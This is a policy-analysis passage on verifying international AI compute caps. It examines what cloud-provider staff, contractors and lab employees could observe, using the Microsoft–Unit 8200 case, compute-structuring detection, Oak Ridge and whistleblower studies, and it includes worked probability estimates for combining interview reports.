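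It also matters whether the additional people are accomplices, who know about the violation, or contractors, who don't. Baker and colleagues refer to potential whistleblowers and human sources, and both can be useful. A tunneler who thinks the site is a bomb shelter won't report an AI cluster, but might tell an intelligence officer how deep and large the halls are. If the inspectorate relied only on voluntary reports, it would miss most of what such contractors know. It could learn more by asking construction firms for lists of recent projects with large power supplies and interviewing the people who wired them.

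A state can reduce the number of outsiders far more than a company can. Military engineers could dig the halls, a state utility could supply the power without an ordinary application, and security services could vet everyone who entered. A state that didn't have to import the chips might not need any foreign or private contractors. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator may involve only a small, closely watched group.

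## Rented computing: what cloud provider employees can see

A developer can rent a large cluster from a cloud provider instead of building one. The provider has no obvious reason to hide the site, and some of its employees know exactly how many chips the customer has and for how long. But they don't work for the company training the model, and most of them may not look at what the chips are computing.

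Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could help regulators much as banks do. A bank identifies its customers, keeps records and asks about odd transactions, although it does not know everything a customer does with the money.

### How a developer rents a cluster

Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips by the hour, but a customer that wants 100,000 chips for one job has to negotiate. The provider must reserve the chips, connect them with a fast network and perhaps build the hall first. The contract typically states the type and number of chips, the site and the dates. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the 87-day reference run would cost about $417 million. The provider's senior managers would almost certainly know about a customer of that size.

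Some customers rent a managed cluster, where the provider installs the operating system, runs the scheduler and monitors the servers. Others rent bare machines and install all the software themselves. Even then, the provider controls the building, the power and usually the network switches, and its technicians replace failed parts.

A cluster operator can see when a single job holds all the chips, which makes them one of the best witnesses to a breached cap. On a managed cluster, the operator works for the cloud provider. When a customer rents bare machines, the operator works for the customer, and the provider's engineers have to infer the job from power use and network traffic.

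Some developers are their own cloud provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. But staff at these providers work for the possible violator, so they are in the same position as the engineers and accountants in earlier sections.

### What each job reveals about the customer

The table describes common practice at a provider that rents to outside companies. Large providers divide these jobs further.

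| Job | Customer's identity | Chips and duration | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and contracts | Legal name, address, negotiators | Number ordered, dates | What the customer chose to tell them |
| Capacity planning | Sometimes only a code name | Number, site, dates, requests for more time | A guess from the network the customer ordered |
| Billing | Legal name, who pays | Chip-hours for each account | No |
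| Customer support | The engineers who ask for help | The servers with the fault | Often, from the customer's description and logs |
| Reliability engineering | Often only an account number | Servers in use, power, traffic | Usually on a managed cluster, by inference on bare machines |
| Security and abuse | Account details, login locations, links between accounts | If they look it up | Only if something seems suspicious |

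Sales staff know the customer best, but they have only its word for what it plans to do. Capacity planners may notice a change of plan. In the reference case, a customer that had reserved the chips for only the 26 days of its declared run would have to ask the planner for another two months. The planner would then have a dated request that an inspector could compare with the declaration. A customer that reserved 87 days from the start would not need to make that request.

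Customer support staff may learn more about a customer's work than the provider's rules intend. When a run slows down and the customer's engineers can't find the cause, they may send support a log with the job's name, the number of steps completed and the number of servers. The support engineer is allowed to read the log because the customer sent it. This is probably the most likely way for a provider's employee to learn that a supposed inference service is a training run.

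Billing clerks can't tell one type of work from another, but they can work out which customers had enough chips to break the cap. Heim and colleagues point out that all the compute available to a customer is an upper limit on any one job, even if nobody knows what the jobs were. A chip running at its full theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second would need

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

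to reach the cap. A customer billed for less than that could not have passed the cap on those chips. The reference customer's bill would reach 28 million chip-hours on day 12 and 208 million by the end. The clerk could therefore put it on a short list for inspection, although this bill, like the one for electricity, doesn't show what the chips were doing.

### What a provider can measure

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of the providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The next table summarizes their findings.

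| Information | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | Partly, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, at the same cost |
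| Code, data and training settings | Normally not | Providers don't normally see it |

The provider's most reliable information is how many chips a customer used and for how long, because the provider controls the hardware and wants to be paid for it. The customer's identity is less certain, since a shell company can have a genuine address and bank account.

Providers already measure power and traffic to improve their services, and these measurements can help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to show the physical signs described earlier and to exchange little data with the internet. A service with millions of users, by contrast, sends and receives data all day. A provider's network engineer can see this difference on bare machines without reading any of the data.

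Heim and colleagues also cite a study in which software distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt the result would hold in a commercial data center, where hardware and jobs vary more than in the tests.

Employees of the provider cannot normally see a customer's model, data, code or test results. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can't confirm whether a customer ran a particular evaluation without access to the customer's code and data. So provider staff could help expose a breached cap or an undeclared run, but they could reveal almost nothing about a concealed capability result.

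If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the key, a cloud provider's storage engineer could copy them and still learn nothing. If only a contract or privacy policy protects the files, the engineer might be able to open them but would break the rules by doing so. An inspectorate that encouraged engineers to break these rules would soon lose the cooperation of providers, whose customers pay for confidentiality. It would do better to ask the engineer for the account number, the dates and the amount of traffic.

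### Confidential computing

Even when stored files and network traffic are encrypted, a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data before it can work on it, so someone who controls the server could copy the contents of its memory. Confidential computing closes much of this gap by running the job in a protected area of the hardware that the provider's administrators can't read. Nvidia has offered it on AI chips since the H100.

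The customer first asks the hardware to prove what software it is running. The hardware calculates a hash of the software that controls the protected area and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If both are correct, the customer releases the key to its data, and the hardware decrypts the data only inside the protected area.

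This mostly affects the administrators and reliability engineers who could otherwise have examined a server's memory. Employees who never had access to the model could observe as much as before. Billing clerks would have the same records, power technicians would see the data hall's power demand, and support staff would receive whatever logs the customer chose to send.

The same technology could also give inspectors better evidence. If a declaration included the hash of the approved training program, a signed hash from the hardware would show whether the customer had loaded that program. Baker and colleagues include confidential computing in the on-chip layer of their verification scheme, which they think could offer the most detailed view of what chips do. But they warn of severe security problems, including suppliers whom one side doesn't trust, and some existing chips might need replacing.

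Unless the agreement requires customers to share the signed hash with inspectors, confidential computing gives a violator more privacy without helping the inspectors.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether a customer was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service prohibit. It chose not to look at the customer's data. On 6 August The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians.

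The Guardian had worked with two other outlets, including +972 Magazine, whose article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to the article, Microsoft engineers worked with the Israeli intelligence unit every day from early 2022 to design a separate area within Azure, and some of them had served in the unit. The unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data there, including secret and top secret material.

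The documents apparently did not say what the project was for. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know its exact purpose, but knew that the unit had run out of storage space and that the files were audio. The source, who was outside Microsoft, thought the rest was easy to guess. Microsoft told the magazine that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls.

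The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. A storage engineer who saw only the number of terabytes could have taken the data for satellite images or backups. To suspect surveillance, the engineer would also have had to know that the customer was an intelligence unit and that it was storing sound. Even the journalists could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200.

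In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said its first review had found no evidence that Azure or its AI services had harmed people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defense ministry had broken the terms of service. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft added that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supply.

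After The Guardian's report, Microsoft announced on 15 August that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. By 25 September the company had found enough evidence to disable some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used only the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's account. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

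In less than six weeks, the second review found evidence that the first had missed or not recognized as important. The first had focused on whether Microsoft's technology was harming people in the war, so its reviewers may not have asked about stored phone calls. Microsoft described the newspaper's allegations as additional and precise. Similarly, an inspectorate can ask dozens of people a general question, such as whether a customer has broken the rules, and still miss a violation, so it should ask about a particular account, site and month.

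Headquarters may also have been slow to learn what employees at the Israeli subsidiary knew. The investigation examined whether those employees had fully informed the company's leaders about the unit's use of Azure, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. It also considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties, according to a Guardian report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). The subsidiary's general manager left in 2026, and the Israeli newspaper Globes linked his departure to the inquiry. Microsoft declined to comment on that report, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*.

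A state that rents a cluster for a secret training run could create the same difficulty deliberately by insisting that only staff with its own security clearance handle the account. Those employees would know the most about the work, and the state would have vetted them all. Staff at headquarters would know only the number of chips and the monthly bill, but the state would have much less influence over them. An inspectorate should therefore talk to both groups.

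Microsoft completed the investigation in June 2026, and neither it nor Covington examined the stored data, according to The Decoder. The published findings support parts of the newspaper's account but do not establish what the files contained, which only the customer's employees could describe.

A provider could recognize a breached compute cap more easily than a breach of the surveillance rule. It can estimate a customer's compute use from its bills, but it can't see whose voices are in stored audio, which determines whether the audio breaks the rule. An undeclared training run is harder to recognize than a breached cap, because someone has to know what type of work the customer is running. In both cases, provider staff would also lack a standard for judging the customer's use, which Microsoft's employees had in their company's terms of service.

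Microsoft's announced changes would help some of these employees. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company plans stricter reviews before it signs contracts related to national security. Sales staff would then have to ask more about intended use. The Decoder reports that the company is also introducing an anonymous reporting channel and reviewing how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States.

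A customer can respond by moving to another provider. JNS, citing Globes, reports that some Israeli defense cloud infrastructure has moved to Amazon and Google, but does not say whether this included the disputed material. Staff at a new provider would not initially know what staff at the old one had learned.

### One run across several accounts

A customer can also use several providers at once, or several accounts with one provider. If five providers each supplied a fifth of the chips in the reference case, each provider's records would show 20,000 chips for 87 days. At 40% utilization, that is enough for 6×10^25 FLOP, which is below the cap. If the customer also divided its business with each provider among four accounts in different names, each account manager would see only 5,000 chips, as many as each site had in the earlier 20-site example, and would have nothing to report even with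 complete knowledge of the account.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could detect such splitting, mostly with records they already keep. The term "structuring" comes from finance, where it means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting threshold. The paper considers developers who divide a run into successive jobs, spread it over several clusters at once, or disguise training as other work.

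Their method first flags every job that might be training, based on its total compute, its speed and the capacity of the network between its servers. They suggest setting the threshold for total compute far below the legal one, for example at 10^24 operations if the legal threshold is 10^26. The method then adds up the customer's flagged jobs, including successive jobs and simultaneous ones that exchange a lot of data, and marks the customer for inspection if the total is too large or the work too fast. They argue that disguising a training run would not help much, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation the run needs.

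The argument rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How secure it is |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can run frontier training | Seferis and Fist think the exact number unimportant, but any provider that doesn't take part leaves a gap |
| Providers can record hardware, time, power and traffic for each job | Mostly sound, though only some record how busy each chip is |
| Providers can establish who their customers are | Doubtful against a state or a company that uses fronts |
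| Providers share reports on large jobs with one another or a central body | Only partly in place, and it needs political agreement |
| The developer wants to finish within about 18 months | Reasonable in a commercial race, less so for a patient state |

The assumption about identity is the weakest, because the method adds up each customer's jobs separately. If twenty accounts belong to twenty apparently unrelated companies, their jobs won't be added together until someone discovers that the companies have the same owner. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks make on risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns a company.

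The method could also flag many lawful customers. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40% utilization. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are enough for more than 7,000 clusters of that size. A few companies own most of those chips, which would reduce the number of customers to question, but an inspector would still need a quick way to clear an ordinary inference service.

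Seferis and Fist defend their claims by reasoning through the possible ways to evade the method, but they did not test it on real cloud records. They acknowledge that it would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between clusters. Experiments they cite had already cut communication about 500-fold, but with only four servers of eight chips each and much smaller models.

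Even if traffic were greatly reduced, a network engineer could still notice it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If each cluster sent out a full copy every 20 minutes, it would send 144 terabytes a day. Backups don't usually run every 20 minutes for three months, so an engineer who at first took this for a large backup might come to doubt it. Compressing the copies or sending them less often would make the pattern easier to overlook.

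Splitting a run limits what the provider's employees can see much more than what the developer's employees can see. Somebody at the developer still has to rent all the accounts, pay for them and make the clusters work together. An inspectorate would have to find that person or combine the providers' records.

### Rules that make providers identify their customers

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed rules in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal's status is unclear. An inspectorate therefore could not assume that American providers have verified the identities of all their large customers.

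The American scheme did not cover domestic customers, so an American developer could have rented the entire reference cluster from an American provider without triggering either duty. Heim and colleagues recommended extending identification to domestic customers who use enough compute for frontier models.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, other governments were also considering reporting duties for AI companies and providers, including those of China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The EU already required data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. This threshold is low enough to cover a cluster of a few hundred chips. But these statistics describe buildings, and a manager can compile them without knowing who rents the machines.

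A treaty rule could turn several of the provider's employees into informed witnesses. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse access to a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of its planned run. The contracts officer who checks the proof would then know what the developer had declared, unlike almost everyone else at the provider. If the proof listed a 26-day run but the customer reserved the cluster for 87 days, the officer would have two documents showing the discrepancy.

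If the reporting threshold were set in chip-hours, a unit billing clerks use, a clerk could report any customer that passes 28 million chip-hours without knowing what a FLOP is. Heim and colleagues also propose that customers declare what kind of work they will do, so that the provider can compare the declaration with its measurements. A reliability engineer with access to these declarations could check whether a cluster with hardly any internet traffic was supposed to be serving millions of users.

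If cloud providers had to identify the real owners of large customers, investigators on the security and abuse team would benefit most. They already look for accounts that share a payment card or login location, usually to catch fraud. With ownership records, they could also notice that four customers with 5,000 chips each belonged to the same developer. They would still miss the developer's sixteen accounts at the other four providers unless those providers shared their records.

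All these employees need somewhere to report what they find. Under the American scheme, providers would have reported to their own government, which might be backing the run. A treaty would have to give the inspectorate direct access to the records and the people who keep them.

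## Joining partial observations from people who did not recognize a violation

Direct access to employees would be useful even if none of them suspected a violation. Most of the engineers, clerks and contractors who encounter one see only one piece of the evidence and have no reason to think it matters. If the inspectorate asks many of them what they have seen and compares their answers, it can sometimes establish a violation that only the people who ordered it knew about.

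### Why people overlook a violation

Most of the work a violation requires is routine. A technician who replaces a network cable on day 60 of the reference run does the same job as on day 6, when the run was still lawful.

A cover story may explain anything that looks odd, for example that hall C is working for a confidential customer. A cover story can also be almost entirely true. The manager could tell everyone that the cluster is training the company's next model, and leave out only that the run should have ended in the fourth week.

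Staff also rarely find it suspicious that they see only part of the work and never see the declaration, because both are normal at large companies.

An interviewer can work around each of these obstacles. Someone who finds the work routine can still give dates and quantities, and someone who believes a cover story can describe what they saw instead of what they were told. The inspectorate can combine the accounts of people who each know one part of the work, and it can show these people the declaration.

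### The uranium workers of Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, about 10,000 young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced uranium for the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Their employers gave them no clue what they were making, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. They operated calutrons, machines that used magnets to separate uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. In 1944 and 1945, the Y-12 plant's 1,152 calutrons produced 140 pounds (64 kg) of uranium-235, enough for one bomb, or an average of about 55 grams per machine.

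Each operator watched a panel of meters and turned knobs to keep the readings within range. The Tennessee Encyclopedia quotes one of them, Ruth Huddleston, telling an interviewer that she had no idea what they were doing and knew only that it would help win the war. Several women remembered coworkers who suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often after asking too many questions.

The National Park Service notes that, despite the secrecy, the operators ran the calutrons more efficiently than scientists did, partly because they called a supervisor when something went wrong instead of trying to fix it themselves. Y-12 had 22,000 workers at its peak, as the engineer Theodore Rockwell recalled in the Department of Energy's *Operating Oak Ridge's Calutrons*, so a great many people could keep a plant running without knowing its purpose.

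The women who operated the calutrons noticed that the magnets pulled bobby pins out of their hair and tugged at screwdrivers in their pockets, according to Amusing Planet's *The Calutron Girls Who Helped Built The Atomic Bomb* (2022). Wynona Arrington Butner, an operator with some training in chemistry, later recalled that she and colleagues with a similar background had guessed that the product was near the bottom of the periodic table, where the heaviest elements are. In *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, President Truman said that more than 65,000 people were operating the project's plants and that "Few know what they have been producing." He said they saw great quantities of material going in and nothing coming out.

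If an operator had told a physicist about a strong magnetic field, a chemist had mentioned a heavy element, and a freight handler had described a plant that took in a lot of material and shipped almost none, the physicist would probably have suspected that the plant was separating isotopes. None of the three would have needed to know that, or to think they were giving away a secret.

Oak Ridge is good evidence that tens of thousands of people can take part in a program without recognizing what it is. It is weaker evidence about how many would have answered an inspector truthfully, because no inspector asked them and most of them presumably supported the war.

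The comparison also fits some AI jobs much better than others. Electricians and repair technicians, like the calutron operators, can do their work without knowing what the machines are for, but an engineer diagnosing a slowdown in a training run needs to know. On the cluster that Lablup described, staff from five organizations had to share measurements to trace one storage fault.

### How AI laboratories divide knowledge

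The published evidence on how AI laboratories divide knowledge is mixed and mostly concerns OpenAI. In July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described a system at OpenAI called "information tenting", in which only employees formally "read in" to a project could see its material or discuss it. The article also reported that OpenAI was developing sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments.

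Accounts from autumn 2026 describe much wider access. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that anybody who could open OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that the company kept much of that code in one shared repository and that some research documents were available on GitHub and Slack. Both articles rely on the same five unnamed people, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

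These accounts are compatible if OpenAI restricts a few projects tightly and shares the rest. The company described roughly this practice to reporters, saying it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. It is also reducing access in general. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of NDTV's sources. The company would probably keep a forbidden run in a restricted system, so an inspectorate shouldn't count on curious engineers to find it by browsing the company's code.

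The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels of protection for the techniques that make AI models better, each meant to stop a more capable spy. Compartmentalization is its central organizing principle. The levels describe what protection would require, not what laboratories do now. According to the report, even level 2 would be a real change from the open sharing common at many organizations. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about what would remain visible to other staff.

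| Level | How the company separates people | What colleagues outside a project might still know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | Much of the project, from shared channels |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive research only with those who need it | The project's name, and who works on it |
| 3 | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorized people and a log of attempts to get in | That the compartment exists, and who has moved into it |
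| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys and shares few systems with others | How much power and how many chips it uses |
| 5 | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and moving data between them takes two people | Deliveries, repairs and power use, if ordinary staff still handle them |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the lowest level with an imaginary company where a researcher asks a colleague about a training method, and the colleague pastes the complete recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read. Many people at such a company could learn about a violation unintentionally. At level 5, even the researchers on a secret run might know only their own part.

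But strict compartmentalization creates records that inspectors could use. From level 3 upward, the company must keep a list of who may enter each compartment. If the agreement gave inspectors access to those lists, they could choose interviewees from every compartment and from the teams that serve several of them. They could also ask why, for example, a compartment with 200 members does not appear in any declaration.

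The facts an inspectorate needs most are different from the secrets laboratories guard most closely. The Wall Street Journal describes the internal designs of models as among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. To check a compute cap, an inspector needs to know how many chips a job used and for how long, and an employee can disclose that without revealing the model's design.

Even a government-run project might not isolate most of its staff. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who helped develop an earlier version of the five levels, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The strictest rules would therefore cover only small groups. Everyone else could still talk to an inspector about the halls, the schedules and colleagues they no longer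 saw.

### What 30 whistleblowers knew

People with such partial observations are seldom among well-known whistleblowers. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about each case, typically spending between 90 minutes and three hours on each.

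At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, though not necessarily every detail. About 80% of those who worked for the organization responsible were mid-level employees or executives. The whistleblowers had also had time to learn about the wrongdoing, which was still ongoing in 80% of all cases.

If we treat the 30 cases as a simple random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of whistleblowers on such lists who knew this much runs from about 74% to 97%. The lists' bias toward famous and successful cases is a greater problem than the small sample. Beri and Baker wanted to include people whose tips came to nothing and cases that nobody reported, but these rarely become public.

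So we cannot tell from the study why fragments are missing. People with fragments may never come forward, because nothing they have seen looks wrong. They may also report what they know and receive no credit, because an investigator completes the story or ignores the tip. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers that year. Some of the unrewarded tips may have contained a useful fact that was not enough to open a case.

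Under either explanation, an inspectorate would have to ask people with partial observations what they saw if they stay silent, and keep and compare any reports they do make, including those that prove nothing individually. Beri and Baker also suggest an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. An engineer worried about a long run could ask the service whether the rules allowed it, and the inspectorate would learn about the run from the question.

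### Letting employees check the declaration

The proposal by Baker and colleagues to let employees check declarations would work roughly as follows.

1. The company regularly sends employees in relevant jobs to a building that the inspectorate has secured, perhaps an office near the company's own. They go in person because the company might film them at work or control their computers, and encrypted messages protect against neither.
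2. Every visit lasts equally long, so that the company cannot identify an informant by the length of the conversation.
3. The company loads the declarations onto the jointly supervised computer mentioned earlier, perhaps with its training code and a breakdown of compute by project.
4. The inspectorate calculates a hash of the files and checks it against the company's declarations elsewhere. The company therefore can't show its staff a more accurate version than the one it filed.
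5. Each employee reads the parts about their own work and can tell the inspectorate privately if something is wrong. The inspectorate can also ask for facts that should match the declaration.

The visits need not take much time. If 500 employees each came for half an hour every three months, the company would lose 1,000 working hours a year, about half of what one full-time employee works. An interviewer who saw ten people a day would need 50 days to see them all, and could just about repeat the round every quarter.

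The company chooses whom to send, so it might leave out the people who know most or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking identities against publications and social media, testing whether visitors have the knowledge their job requires, and comparing the number of people in each role with the usual number. An impostor could also reveal the deception during the visit.

To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose and which questions inspectors may ask. Employees could describe a violation in general terms and say where to find more information, but they could share models, data or code only using technology that kept them confidential. If an inspector pressed for secrets, the employee could tell the company, which could complain.

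But this safeguard also helps a company that is cheating. If managers are allowed to ask employees what inspectors asked them, they can learn which hall or month is under suspicion and prepare the employees who will be interviewed next. Inspectors could reduce this problem by asking everyone with the same job the same questions about many weeks and halls, most of them chosen at random.

The greatest weakness, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company might compartmentalize its work so well and choose such loyal staff that all the accomplices lie. If only six people can contradict the company's declaration and all six lie, the visits will reveal nothing.

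A company hiding a larger operation can tell its technicians and storage engineers what to conceal, but that makes them accomplices who might report it. If it leaves them ignorant, they have no reason to lie and don't know which answers could expose the violation. It could also tell everyone to say as little as possible, but if 40 people who normally remember their work well all claimed to remember little about the same few months, that would be a reason to inspect the site.

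Scher points out a precedent for interviews in arms control: the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. He also suggests that a researcher's country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But if that country's government is responsible for the violation, having an official in the room will discourage honest answers, so a private interview is more useful.

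### Questions that ask for facts

If an inspector asks "Has your company broken the agreement?", even an honest witness will usually say "no", because they don't know what the company declared. It is better to ask what the witness saw or did, which they can report without judging whether it was allowed. The inspectorate then compares the answers with the company's declarations.

| Job | Question | What the inspectorate compares the answer with |
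|---|---|---|
| Repair technician | In which halls did you replace parts in the second week of March, and roughly how many? | Declared list of halls in use, spare-parts orders |
| Power technician | When did the regular rise and fall in power begin, and when did it stop? | Dates of declared runs, the utility's readings |
| Storage engineer | Which jobs were saving checkpoints in April, and how often? | Declared runs, file dates |
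| Cluster operator | What was the largest number of servers that one job held in May, and for how many days? | Declared size and length of runs, scheduler records |
| On-call training engineer | Which checkpoint did the run start from, and had it passed 17 trillion tokens when you left? | Declared starting model and total compute, training log |
| Evaluation engineer | Which tests did you run in June, and on which versions of the model? | Test results the company filed, version records |
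| Fixed-asset accountant | How many AI chips were in the register on 30 June? | Declared number, suppliers' lists of serial numbers |
| Server installer | At which addresses did you install AI servers this year, and how many racks at each? | Declared sites, delivery papers |
| Cloud capacity planner | Which large customers asked to keep their chips longer than planned? | Length of the runs those customers declared |

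Some of these questions touch on trade secrets. A company might object to revealing how many tokens it used to train a model, so the inspector asks the training engineer only whether the run passed a threshold. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, the threshold is 17 trillion tokens, just above the point where the run exceeds the cap. The inspectorate needs to know the model's size to choose the threshold, but the engineer does not have to know why the inspector chose it.

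Inspectors should ask some questions whose answers they already know. If a technician correctly remembers a power failure in February, their account of March is more credible. If they get it wrong, they may have a poor memory or be reciting a rehearsed account. Inspectors should also ask how the person knows, since "I replaced the cable" is better evidence than "people said that hall was busy".

If the inspectorate asks employees questions, they never see the company's declaration, but the inspectorate learns some details of the company's work. If it shows them the declaration instead, they learn what the company has told the inspectorate, but may need to disclose only that one line is false. An employee who finds a false line knows about the violation and has to decide whether to report it, whereas someone who has only answered questions may never realize that their answers mattered.

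### How four answers can reveal a breached cap

Suppose inspectors interview staff on day 60 of the reference run. The company has declared that its run ended on day 26, at 9×10^25 FLOP. None of those interviewed has seen that declaration.

A researcher on another project complains that she should have received the chips in week five and is still waiting. A power technician remembers that demand has risen and fallen in the same rhythm since the beginning, apart from short interruptions. A repair technician mentions that power drops in every hall whenever one card fails. A storage engineer reports that a job is still saving checkpoints of the same size to the same folder as in the first week.

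The researcher's complaint shows that the chips are still in use. The rhythm suggests training, and the drops in power suggest that one job occupies the whole site. All of that would also be true if the declared run had ended on day 26 and the company had started a second, lawful run the next day. The storage engineer's answer makes a second run much less likely, because a new run would normally save its checkpoints somewhere else.

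The analyst can now estimate the total. If 100,000 chips have worked on one job for 60 days at 40% utilization, they have performed

4×10^19 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1×10^26 FLOP,

about twice the cap. As calculated earlier, only an implausibly low utilization would have kept them below it. No interviewee passes all four tests, but their answers and the inspectorate's copy of the declaration pass them together. The storage engineer's folder also tells inspectors which files to ask for first.

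### When five reports count as one

Combining reports can also make an innocent company look guilty. Suppose that before any interviews, the inspectorate puts the probability of a violation at a given site at 1%. Five employees then each report that training was still going on at day 40, two weeks after the declared end. An employee has a 60% chance of making such a report at a site with a violation and a 20% chance at an innocent site, because people there may misremember dates or mistake other work for training. Each report is therefore three times as likely if there was a violation.

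To combine the reports, the analyst converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by three for each independent report. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so five reports give

3^5 ÷ 99 = 243 ÷ 99 ≈ 2.45,

or a probability of 2.45 ÷ 3.45 ≈ 71%.

This is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that at an innocent site one mistaken report would not make another more likely. Suppose a transformer failed on day 10 and stopped the declared run for three weeks. The run resumed on day 31 and ended on day 47, after the 26 days of computing that the company had declared. All five employees truthfully remember training on day 40, and their reports share this harmless cause. The five reports then count as one, and the probability is only 3 ÷ 102, or about 3%.

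Reports are often only partly independent of one another. If three of five engineers saw the same screen and the other two relied on separate records, their accounts count as three independent reports.

| Independent reports | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Even a rare harmless cause can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose that 2% of innocent sites have a long interruption that leads all five employees to report late training. Five reports would then occur at about 2% of innocent sites and at 0.6^5, or 7.8%, of sites with a violation. The five reports are therefore only about four times as likely at a site with a violation, and the probability of a violation is about 4%. If the analyst can rule out an interruption, that probability returns to about 71%.

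The analyst should therefore look for evidence that would differ between the two explanations. If the transformer failed, repair tickets and new checkpoints would have stopped between days 10 and 31, and the utility would have recorded a drop of about 120 MW. Neither would have happened if the company continued its run. The utility's record is the best check because the AI company doesn't keep it, although a state that owns the utility could alter it. Inspectors should check for a gap in these records before asking the company for an explanation, because the company could invent a transformer failure if it knew what they suspected.

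Inspectors can check whether several reports have a single source by asking each person when they first learned of the late training and from whom. If five engineers all heard about it from the same colleague, their reports should count as one, and inspectors should interview the colleague. Identical wording or the same mistaken date can also suggest a shared source. Reports from people with different employers and different records, such as a storage engineer and a gas supplier's clerk, are less likely to share a mistake, though both could still be describing the same lawful run.

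Inspectors must also count the people who noticed nothing. If ten employees were in a position to see late training and only five reported it, the other five are evidence of innocence. At a site with a violation, 40% of employees would fail to report it, compared with 80% at an innocent site, so each such answer halves the odds. Five reports and five denials give

243 ÷ 32 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.077,

or a probability of about 7%. An analyst who kept only the five incriminating interviews would have arrived at 71%. Denials count for less if the employees may be lying, and for nothing if they could not have seen the training.

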